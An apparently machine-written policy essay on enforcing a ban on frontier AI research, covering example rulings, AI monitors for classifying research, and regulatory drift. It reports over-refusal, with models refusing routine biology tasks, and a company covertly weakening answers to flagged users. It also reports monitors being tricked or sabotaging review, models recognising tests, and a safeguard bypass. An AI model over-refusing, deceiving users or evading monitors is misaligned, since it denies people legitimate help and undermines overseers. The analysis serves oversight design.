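The neural network team whose repair halved its training cost was doing interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network. Interpretability research has produced findings like this. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes researchers who identified the parts of a model most sensitive to particular languages and got significant gains by updating less than 1 percent of the model. This made it cheaper to adapt an existing model, which matters less than halving the cost of training a new one.

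The enforcer should clear the study of the fault and refer the training change. The classification of the change depends on whether it saves at least a quarter compared with the best published method, but the team has compared it only with its own earlier method. A 30-day hold on the change gives the enforcer time to test it on small language models of two sizes.

The team can keep studying the fault during the hold, but it can't share the code or describe the change. Before publishing the diagnosis, it should show the draft to three cleared specialists who haven't seen the change and ask them to look for a cheaper way to train. If they find the team's change within a week, the diagnosis reveals the method and has to wait too.

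The enforcer would prohibit further work on the change if the saving was confirmed at a quarter or more. It would clear the change if the saving disappeared against the best published method, or if the saving was below a quarter at both sizes and not growing.

#### A protein model with a transferable architecture

A drug laboratory designs a new network to predict how proteins bind to each other. The draft permits application-specific research only if it does not advance general capabilities, so the enforcer can't classify the project by its declared task alone. The classification depends on whether the design still beats standard ones without the parts that use knowledge of proteins.

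The laboratory can disable those parts and report what happens. If the advantage disappears, the enforcer should clear the project. If most of the advantage remains, the enforcer should refer the design and have its own staff try it on a small text model, without publishing the result. Meanwhile, the laboratory can keep using the model and publish its protein predictions, but not the code or a description of the network.

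If the design beats the best published text models by the material margin, the enforcer should prohibit any attempt to develop it for text. The protein work can continue as controlled research, under a licence that keeps the design confidential. This confidentiality hinders biology research, because other laboratories can't check or reuse the design. If the design does no better than existing ones on text at either test size, the laboratory can publish everything.

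#### An evaluation suite usable as a training environment

A nonprofit builds 2,000 office and programming tasks on simulated computers, along with a program to score the result of each task. It wants to find out when AI agents can do dangerous work without help. A developer could use the same tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely.

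The enforcer should allow this as controlled research, without a referral, because the facts are already clear. Measuring a finished model doesn't advance it, and the draft relies on evaluations of mid-sized models to track progress. The decision depends on who can run the scoring programs and how often.

The licence should require the nonprofit to keep the tasks and scoring programs on its own computers. A developer could submit a model for up to ten runs and receive only a total score each time, which is too little feedback to train on. Some developers won't want to hand over a model, so the tests may have to run in a monitored facility that neither side controls.

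A suite that only tested whether models refuse to help poisoners would need no licence, since training on it would mainly teach refusal. If the nonprofit wanted to release all the tasks and scoring programs, the enforcer would first have to train a small model on them and see whether its general ability rose. Describing the suite as a safety test would not be evidence either way.

#### Distributed training built for medical privacy

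Twenty hospitals want to train a tumour-spotting model together without sending patients' scans to one another. Each would train on its own scans and send the others only the changes to the model's weights. Published techniques can already do this for small models. The hospitals' engineers also propose a new way to compress the changes a thousandfold, and their early tests suggest it works on language models too.

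One full set of changes to a network with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection takes almost four and a half hours, so training across ordinary internet connections is impractical. Thousandfold compression reduces the sending time to 16 seconds. The classification therefore depends on whether the compression works on large general-purpose models.

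The enforcer should clear the tumour project if it uses published techniques, and prohibit the new compression method. The draft restricts decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, whatever the methods' purpose. The compression method would also weaken the enforcer. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips so that operators can run existing models but not train new ones, but this check would fail if training needed much less communication.

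The draft doesn't let people network small stockpiles of chips to exceed the 16-H100 limit, so the hospitals must keep their combined total below it or use declared facilities. The enforcer could clear the compression method if it depended on some feature of medical scans, or if tests showed that it failed as networks grew.

#### A technique that makes models follow instructions better

A university group finds a new way to train a finished model to follow long, complicated instructions. The group calls this alignment research, and the label is partly justified, since a model that ignores an instruction to stop is dangerous. But a model that follows instructions better is also more useful for almost everything, including AI research. Gundlach and colleagues list instruction training among the methods that change a model's usefulness without making pretraining more efficient, so the ruling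 about training costs doesn't settle this case.

The enforcer should refer an ambiguous AI project for review. Its classification depends on whether the technique lets a model do work it couldn't do before or only makes it do familiar work more reliably. Comparing scores alone could mislead, because a model that doesn't follow the required format loses marks even when its answer is correct. A red team should instead compare the best performance it can get from the model with and without the technique on hard tasks, such as running AI experiments.

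For 60 days, the group could continue working with existing small models but could not release the code or the trained weights. The draft also prohibits post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 operations, so the group would have to stay below that limit whatever the review found.

If the technique mainly made the model better at obeying limits, such as staying out of a forbidden folder, the enforcer should clear it. If it let the model complete AI research projects that the red team couldn't get from the untreated model, the enforcer should prohibit it. This comparison will matter more over time, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

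### Where stricter and looser bans would differ

The website's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models. A looser rule might limit only large training runs and finished systems, without restricting research.

| Project | Defender of the stricter ban | Defender of the looser ban |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability finding | Restrict the training change even if it saves 2 percent | Clear it, and lower the computing cap if training gets cheaper |
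| Protein model | Restrict the design if it helps frontier models at all | Clear it |
| Evaluation suite | Restrict its use for training, and perhaps the suite itself as a way of generating training data | Clear it and let the nonprofit publish |
| Hospital training | Restrict research on any decentralised method, however small the model | Clear the method and keep track of the chips |
| Instruction following | Restrict it, because *Article II* counts post-training as a method of creating frontier models | Clear it unless the resulting system is itself banned |

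The stricter side can argue that reviewers are bad at judging how much a method will matter, and Gundlach and colleagues' results support this. Under a rule against any improvement, reviewers don't have to make that prediction, at least until officials have to sort the restricted work into controlled and banned categories.

Defenders of the looser ban can argue that nobody can find a project that runs on eight chips, so banning such projects would bind only honest researchers. Scher agrees that such clusters are effectively undetectable, but a ban can still deter people who are unlikely to be caught. Scher guesses informally that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Defenders of the looser ban also have to answer Barnett's conclusion that computing caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods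 dramatically.

The case for the stricter rule is strongest for decentralised training, because a mistaken clearance could let others train models undetected, making later violations harder to discover. Supporters of the looser rule are right that most application research poses little danger, so the enforcer should clear the protein model unless its design works without the protein-specific parts.

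### Accidental discoveries

A team may make a prohibited discovery while doing permitted work, as the neural network team did. The website's *Article IX* would require every country to set up an agency with secure facilities for reporting and containing such discoveries. The agency would share the reports with the treaty body's Research Controls division. The Scher draft has nearly the same provision.

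The team should stop that line of work, secure its notes and code, and report within a day. It can continue the unaffected parts of the project. The enforcer should confirm receipt and name one or two people with whom the team may discuss the result. Without this permission, a scientist who asked a colleague to check for a mistake might break the rules, because both drafts forbid sharing prohibited research.

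The report should begin with what the discovery does and how large the effect seems to be, and leave out how it works. Every country in the agreement has a representative in the Research Controls division, so a full report could reveal the method to all of their governments. The national agency can keep the method sealed and let a few inspectors examine it if they doubt the description.

Article IX requires penalties proportionate to the severity of a violation, but it doesn't provide for leniency toward people who report themselves. An enforcer should promise it, because a researcher who expects punishment has good reason to delete the files and keep the idea. The enforcer should also compensate researchers for lost work. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions, but it also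 lets the inventors claim compensation.

The duty to report should depend on a measurement, such as a 25% saving in the team's own tests. A vaguer duty could punish researchers for honestly misreading a result, as the 2026 biology policy can. A team that missed a discovery because it looked unimpressive in a small experiment should face no penalty, but it should have to report the discovery once a later test reaches that threshold.

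Containment may not last, since the researchers can't forget what they found and another team may find it independently. The enforcer shouldn't publish a list of sealed discoveries, because readers would learn where to look. If a second team reports the same method, the enforcer should tell that team to stop and nothing more. It should also start planning for the method to become public, for example by working out how much lower the computing cap would have to be.

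## Using an AI monitor to classify research

An enforcer may need test runs, outside specialists and red teams to classify one doubtful project, such as the hospitals' compression method. First, though, someone has to find the doubtful projects among thousands of ordinary ones. An AI monitor could do much of the reading, but current systems make many mistakes on this kind of task, so the enforcer has to limit the consequences of the monitor's answers.

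### What the monitor would read

Four of the 28 methods in Scher's catalogue rely on automated reading of what researchers write or run. They apply to organisations and chips that inspectors already know about.

Under pre-registration, researchers would file their plans before starting, and an automated screen could pick out plans that might fall under the ban. Scher expects this to be much faster than the ethics boards and drug regulators that review medical studies in advance. Its main use would be to prevent accidental violations. It could also remove an excuse, since in Scher's view prohibited work could then go ahead only if the authorities misclassified a plan or someone avoided registering it. The neural network team is an exception, because its plan was honest but contained no sign of the discovery. Scher acknowledges that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to.

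Code review would be more likely to catch the team's discovery, because the new training method would appear in the code as soon as somebody wrote it. Scher proposes that an AI screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. It would report only compliance findings, such as that some code contains a new training algorithm, without showing a human inspector how the algorithm works. That would protect trade secrets and keep inspectors from taking a prohibited method home. But outsiders would have to confirm that the review happens every time, and that the reviewing AI is skilled, hard to trick and not sabotaging the process.

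A third check applies when someone trains a model on a monitored cluster. The developer would submit the code, and the monitor would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This is aimed at people who develop a method on a few hidden chips and then need a large cluster to exploit it. The monitor's task is easier here than in pre-registration, because it only has to compare a method with existing ones, not forecast a discovery.

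The last method is to monitor how people use AI models. Classifiers, which are AI systems that sort text into categories, would check users' requests and the models' answers and use of software tools for prohibited research. Many AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses, so Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder.

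Checks on training and use can't reach unmonitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. This challenge will become harder if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a violator would then need chips but no human experts. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be more effective against covert projects. An AI monitor is therefore mainly useful for sorting declared work.

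### How well classifiers sort requests now

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier similar to a monitor for capability research. It screens for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips. Anthropic intended it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users flagged by the classifier would initially get deliberately weakened answers without being told, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that the classifier might flag more harmless requests. In a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), the company explained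 that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and make few mistakes.

An enforcer should accept the extra false positives and tell researchers when the monitor flags their work. Researchers can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, and without their complaints the enforcer would lose one of the best ways to find its own errors. The 0.03 percent figure doesn't show how accurate the hidden version was, because it includes both correct and mistaken flags.

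Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others. A research ban would face the same objection if one developer ran the monitor used to inspect its rivals.

Anthropic's classifiers for other subjects deliberately block some requests that are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin." After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

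Anthropic started with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewritten rules cut blocks by about 85 percent in tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than at Fable 5's launch, despite a wider safety margin.

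These figures show progress, but none of them is an overall error rate. They also come from a context where false positives do little harm, because a flagged user can usually still get an answer from a less capable model. A research team that has to stop work loses much more, so an enforcer shouldn't copy the company's settings.

Two independent biology tests measured both kinds of error. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* used 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones.

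| Test | Harmless work refused | Dangerous work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LatchBio: research tasks, some with a concealed hazard (16 combinations of model and software) | 7% to 74% | 38% to 99% |
| SecureBio: written questions (52 models) | 0% to 25% | Almost none to more than 90% |

The best models did far better on SecureBio's test, probably because danger is easier to see in a written question. In LatchBio's test, nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A flag from a monitor like that would make it less likely that a project was dangerous. The combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (a correlation of 0.91). LatchBio concluded that refusals depended on surface wording. Words such as "pathogen" triggered them, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file could pass unnoticed.

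LatchBio also asked models to judge whether someone should accept a task, which is closer to a monitor's job than doing the task. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught only slightly more of the concealed hazards, between 14.5 and 19.6 percent, compared with 13 percent when doing the tasks. False positives seem to have risen too. In one setup, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20 percent of routine tasks as a judge, compared with 4 percent when doing them. These results are preliminary because the company's own filter blocked many tasks before the model could consider them.

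SecureBio found that overcautious models mostly refused harmless questions closely related to dangerous ones. A research monitor would probably make most of its mistakes on the same kind of borderline case, where the enforcer most needs help.

An AI monitor's accuracy could also change without notice. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30 percent more of SecureBio's dangerous questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer. Gemini didn't refuse more harmless questions after the change, so developers can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made fewer of both errors than an earlier model.

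Rival governments would want a monitor they could each inspect, which favours openly available models. But LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* found that the open classifiers it tested leaned toward missing threats.

### Judging content and checking identity

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage. The requests differed only in their opening words, but all three models refused one and carried out the other.

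Their remedy is to ignore the stated intent and rate the technical content of a request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer shows
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such a request

The ratings separate requests that a rule based on topic would treat alike. For example, standard catalogues of attack techniques put a request to make software start automatically on a Windows computer in the same category as a similar request for a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues gave the Windows request a lower risk rating and judged it more common in legitimate work. A company could therefore allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one. Under the framework, the company makes that choice, and it might, for instance, answer only when the risk is low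 and the defensive benefit is at least moderate.

A research monitor could borrow the first two scales by rating how much of a prohibited advance a project would complete and how large the advance would be. It should leave out the defensive benefit, because lawmakers have already decided which benefits justify an exemption. The frequency scale would work badly. An unusual request to a cybersecurity model may be a weak sign of malice, but research is supposed to be unusual, so the monitor would flag projects for being original.

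Linder and colleagues did not solve automatic scoring. They relied on human experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Their framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss a harmful project spread over many requests. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI found that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so the company looks for patterns over time. A research monitor should likewise read a project's plans, code and results together.

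In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argued that the content of an ambiguous request isn't enough to judge it, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. Under this proposal, an AI company would answer such requests only for users who had passed a check. In one example, anyone could ask about basic biology, an identity check would unlock gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certificate would unlock questions about viral surface proteins. A basic identity check would cost under $2 per user.

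Wybitul estimated that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of all queries. That is a small burden for an AI company, but it could affect most of the questions a virologist asks in a working day. The scheme would also link people's names to their questions, creating a risk of surveillance and leaks. It could shut out scientists in countries that don't issue the required certificates. Wybitul presented the scheme as a concept and had not tested it.

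AI companies have since adopted versions of the idea. OpenAI offers one biology model only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Anthropic gives approved cybersecurity users several tiers of wider access, but in every tier it prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

A research enforcer could count a verified identity in favour of granting a licence for controlled research. It should not allow prohibited research on that basis, because other developers can use a cheaper training method regardless of who discovered it.

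Identity checks also reveal little about purpose. Anthropic explains that some legitimate security tests look just like attacks, and that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A monitor that has only a project's text can't establish:

- whether the researchers are who they claim to be and have the permission they claim
- whether the written plan is the one they intend to follow
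- whether the project is part of a larger one elsewhere
- who else will receive the results
- what the researchers will do with a new method

Human inspectors can check some of these facts in contracts, licences and grant records. The researchers themselves may not have settled the last of these facts yet. A monitor should therefore report a stated purpose as a claim, not as evidence. Current models don't do this reliably. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another recent model did.

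### How much the monitor should interpret

The article *Law-Following AI* argues that leading AI systems can now reason about ordinary legal text with some reliability. It therefore rejects legal scholars' earlier assumption that a computer could follow a law only if programmers translated it into code. It proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles refuse to act illegally, and suggests that they could consult lawyers in hard cases.

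That proposal concerns an agent's own conduct. If the agent is too cautious, its user loses some help. A monitor judges other people's conduct, so if it is too cautious, it can stop their lawful work.

An enforcer could tell its monitor to follow the letter of a rule, follow its purpose, or abstain when the answer is unclear. The table compares these options using the hypothetical ruling from earlier, which covers any method that cuts the cost of training general-purpose models by at least a quarter.

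| Hypothetical project | Letter | Purpose | Abstain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that reliably saves 24 percent at every size | Clear | Prohibit, since it brings superintelligence closer | Clear, because the limit is plain |
| A student's trick that saves 30 percent on a toy language model and nothing on larger ones | Prohibit, if a toy model counts as general-purpose | Clear | Refer, because "general-purpose" is unclear |
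| A tool that lets a finished model run AI experiments without making training cheaper | Clear, because the ruling mentions only training costs | Prohibit | Refer, because the ban is broader than the ruling |

A monitor that applies the letter of the ban makes decisions that are easy to predict and check, but it can allow research that reaches a banned result by an unforeseen route, or block a harmless exercise. Applying the ban's purpose avoids both mistakes if the monitor understands that purpose correctly. But it would also let the monitor stretch the ban to cover most of the field, much as an enforcer could by punishing violations of a ban's "spirit".

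Consistency is another reason to leave the monitor little to interpret. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) asked models questions about controlled drugs and other dual-use science. Consistency fell from 85 percent with a single wording to 65 percent with five. Those models are old now, but Linder and colleagues' paired requests show that wording still mattered in 2026. Both studies tested whether models would answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how consistently a model would interpret a statute.

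Human reviewers are inconsistent too, as when the research ethics boards split over the same study. But each board reviews a limited number of projects, while one monitor could apply the same misreading to every laboratory in a country.

Abstaining leaves unclear cases to people, but it takes up their time, and a monitor that refers every project saves them no work. The monitor should probably apply the rule's wording where it is clear and refer a project when a term is unclear or a fact is missing. If the wording doesn't seem to serve the rule's purpose, as may be true of the 24 percent saving, the monitor should clear the project and send a separate note to the officials who write the rulings. They can change the limit for future projects, and the researchers can rely on the limit in force when they started.

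### A specification for a narrow monitor

An enforcer that follows this approach could set these limits:

1. The monitor answers one fixed question, such as whether a project contains a method that cuts training costs by a quarter or more. It does not report tax fraud, copied code or anything else it finds in the files.
2. Every flag cites the rule and the passage in the plan or code that may fall under it.
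3. The monitor gives a probability and names any missing fact that could change it.
4. It may clear plainly permitted work, but it must refer every other project to people. The researchers receive notice of the referral.
5. It has no power to prohibit a project, suspend an account, slow anyone's work or impose a penalty.
6. The enforcer uses the files only for this check, deletes them after a fixed period and never trains another AI system on them.

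The last limit protects privacy and also helps contain the methods that the ban targets. The monitor would read unpublished work from many laboratories, and a model trained on those files could spread those methods. Scher warns that monitoring tools without adequate safeguards could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, so the limits also need legal force.

For the neural network team, the monitor might cite the ruling on training costs, point to the lines of code that change how the weights update, and estimate a 60 percent chance that the change cuts those costs by at least a quarter. It would also note that the team had compared the change only with its own earlier method, so a human reviewer would know which test to order.

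The monitor should give one answer for a whole project, even if it reads thousands of files. Wybitul cites a false-refusal rate of around 0.5 percent for one set of AI classifiers. If a monitor wrongly flagged harmless code changes at that rate, and its mistakes were independent, a harmless project with 1,000 changes would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one false flag. If any single flag led to a referral, nearly every large project would need a human review.

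The monitor also needs an up-to-date record of published methods. In a draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, a technique that got a model to find the flaw would have rated as severe. It would now rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A research monitor with an outdated record would keep flagging methods that everyone already uses.

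Before relying on the monitor, the enforcer should test it on projects whose correct classification is known. These should include permitted projects described in alarming words and banned projects described in dull language, with several wordings of each. The enforcer should repeat the test after every update and at regular intervals, because the models in SecureBio's study changed quickly. Scher points out that evaluators lack methods that work well on models that can recognise a test. Mixing the known cases into the monitor's ordinary work would make them harder to recognise.

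A convincing test needs many banned examples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of banned projects, an enforcer would need to test it on at least 59 of them, and it would have to catch every one. For AI research, the enforcer could start with the 36 pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued and ask whether the monitor would have flagged each one when it was new. A perfect score would show, with the same confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 8 percent. The monitor's training data would probably also include those innovations, so it might recognise them as important without being able to judge an unfamiliar method. Unpublished discoveries would make a better test, but the enforcer would have to get them from the developers it regulates and keep them secret.

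## Keeping the mandate from growing or eroding

Even with accurate reviewers and a well-tested monitor, an enforcer can end up applying a different ban from the one lawmakers adopted. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift. In articles from 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained why a legislature often can't reverse it.

Suppose the House wants a ban to cover 10 percent of AI research, the Senate 15 percent and the president 30 percent. A new law needs all three to agree, and they compromise on 15. If the enforcer later applies the ban to 25 percent, both chambers will want to narrow it, but the president prefers 25 to 15 and can veto the bill. If the enforcer covers only 11 percent, the House will block any correction. Unless Congress overrides a veto, the enforcer can choose any level between 10 and 30 percent and no new law will change it.

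McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators try to control an agency in advance through procedures because correcting it afterwards is so hard. Legislators make the agency give notice, collect evidence and hear from the groups the law affects, and those groups alert legislators if the agency strays.

Under a research ban, most complaints about the enforcer would come from teams whose projects it stopped, because they know about the decision and can go to a legislator. When the enforcer wrongly clears a project, the people it endangers usually don't find out. A ban will therefore probably tend to erode in years without an accident and grow after one.

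### How a mandate grows

Reviewers who worry about their careers have a reason to stop doubtful projects, even ones permitted under the lawmakers' threshold. If a project they cleared leads to an accident, investigators can trace the decision to them, but if they stop a project, nobody can tell what discovery was lost.

Vague terms and measurement errors let this caution build up. Under the hypothetical ruling, a method is material if it cuts training costs by at least 25 percent. One reviewer stops a method that saves 24 percent because the tests could be off by a point. The next stops one that saves 22 percent because it closely resembles the last case. After a few more such decisions, the enforcer is stopping methods that save 10 percent, although nobody decided to lower the threshold.

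An enforcer may also watch permitted work to protect the ban. Under Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could interview researchers in fields adjacent to restricted research, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would do so with good reason, because a violator would probably hide in an adjacent field. But each adjacent field has adjacent fields of its own, so the monitoring could keep spreading. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An enforcer that moved from the first group to the second would watch about 14 times as many people under the same ban.

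Officials also put existing powers to new uses. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to support military production and later widened its definition of "national defense" several times. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the Commerce Department had used one section of the act mostly to survey industries. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers of powerful AI models continually report their safety tests. LawAI thought the published legal objections were weak but found this use historically unusual.

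### How a mandate erodes

The companies that a ban restricts have more at stake in each ruling than anyone else, so they send more lawyers and more requests. Suppose an enforcer receives 100 requests to narrow the ban and two to widen it, all without merit. If it wrongly grants 5 percent of them, it will narrow the ban about five times and probably never widen it, even though it treats both sides alike.

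Capture, in which an enforcer comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery if the enforcer depends on companies for experts and computers. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the US government technical staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests and research. That help probably improves the tests, and there is no evidence that it has made the evaluators lenient. But an evaluator who needs a company's computers next month has a reason to avoid a fight with it now. A research enforcer should own enough hardware to run its own small tests.

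Researchers can also relabel banned work. The Scher draft encourages "application-specific" research, which gives anyone with a general method a reason to name an application for it.

An outdated list can weaken a ban even without pressure to weaken it, as happened with the Novichok nerve agents. US biosecurity officials have moved from lists of pathogens toward judging risk, which avoids that problem but makes the wording vaguer. If inspectors instead allowed only training methods on a *permitted* list and nobody updated it, the ban would grow to cover every new method, including harmless ones.

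### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would insure more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review that included engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker. Nobody from the US government took part. Both companies later paid heavy fines over concerns that they had helped China's missile programme, as Hoffner recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020).

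The concern was mainly about information on the rocket, which the satellite's export licence didn't cover. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser control of satellites. In 1998, after a visible failure, Congress expanded the mandate by ordering satellites back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. Because the listing was now required by statute, officials could not reverse it on their own.

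American manufacturers soon complained of lost business. In a 2007 study by the Air Force and Commerce, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. That was about 1 percent of US space revenue but 17 percent of foreign sales. The US share of world satellite manufacturing had fallen from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. European companies were also advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly free of parts that the munitions rules controlled. Lost foreign sales for 2009 to 2012 were between $988 million and $2 billion, according to a later Commerce survey.

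Breaking Defense cited a much larger Aerospace Industries Association estimate of $21 billion in manufacturing revenue lost from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year. The revenue loss averages about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss in the 2007 study. The two figures measure different things, and both rely on an industry that wanted the rules changed.

Hoffner argued that the story of American decline was badly overstated:

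- The US share rose to 69 percent in 2013, while the munitions rules still applied.
- The statistics count revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order. Many satellites counted in 1996–1998 were therefore ordered under munitions rules too.
- The fall in market share coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession.
- The most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain controlled American parts, because several suppliers had neglected to get licences.

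These points refute the claim that the rules drove American companies out of the market. They don't show that the rules cost those companies little, because, as Hoffner accepted, the US share might have been higher without them. Reports of lost sales are better evidence of the cost than market share is, even though companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses.

In May 2011 the State and Defense departments reported that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Congress then had to change the law. Most of the new rules took effect on 10 November 2014, three and a half years after the report, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*. The reform kept the restrictions on China. It also kept launch vehicles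 and some satellite hardware under the old controls, according to de Selding's *Has U.S. satellite export reform worked?*. In 1998 Congress could likewise have addressed its original worry about China by restricting exports to China, without treating a satellite sale to France as an arms deal.

### The withdrawal of two AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this testing authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including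 the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller public explanation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said they imposed the control only after it refused. If Sacks was right about the danger, officials had good reason to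 act quickly, since attackers could have used the flaw during an ordinary rulemaking.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) answered that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique.

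The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but restricted foreigners from everywhere. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

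In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), House members asked whether Commerce had skipped a required interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified in July that no interagency review took place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* in August that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though he conceded that no single step did. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that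 the government had still not published its framework for these reviews, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

Conner's description of the practice is persuasive. A request is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it, and Anthropic lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks after refusing one. But he goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The order's disclaimer was only that its own section did not authorise licensing, and it left Commerce's powers under other laws unchanged. Anyone drafting a narrow mandate should expect a government to use other laws in the same way. Limiting one agency's powers does little if another agency can stop the same work under an older law, so the ban should specify which powers the government may use against research and rule out the others.

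The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, proposed that developers disclose any sufficiently capable system "no matter the stage of development". That would extend the reviews beyond product releases to systems that companies are still researching.

### A power to rewrite the definition

The Scher draft would give its enforcer a much more direct way to expand its own mandate. Under Article VIII, the treaty body's Research Controls division interprets the categories of restricted research and decides which work is controlled and which is prohibited. It may also modify "the definition of restricted research" when conditions change, or when a researcher, an organisation or a member country asks. Under Article IX, the same division develops the methods for checking compliance. Another clause ties changes by the treaty body to the process in Article III, so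 the division's freedom to expand its mandate depends largely on how strictly that process binds it.

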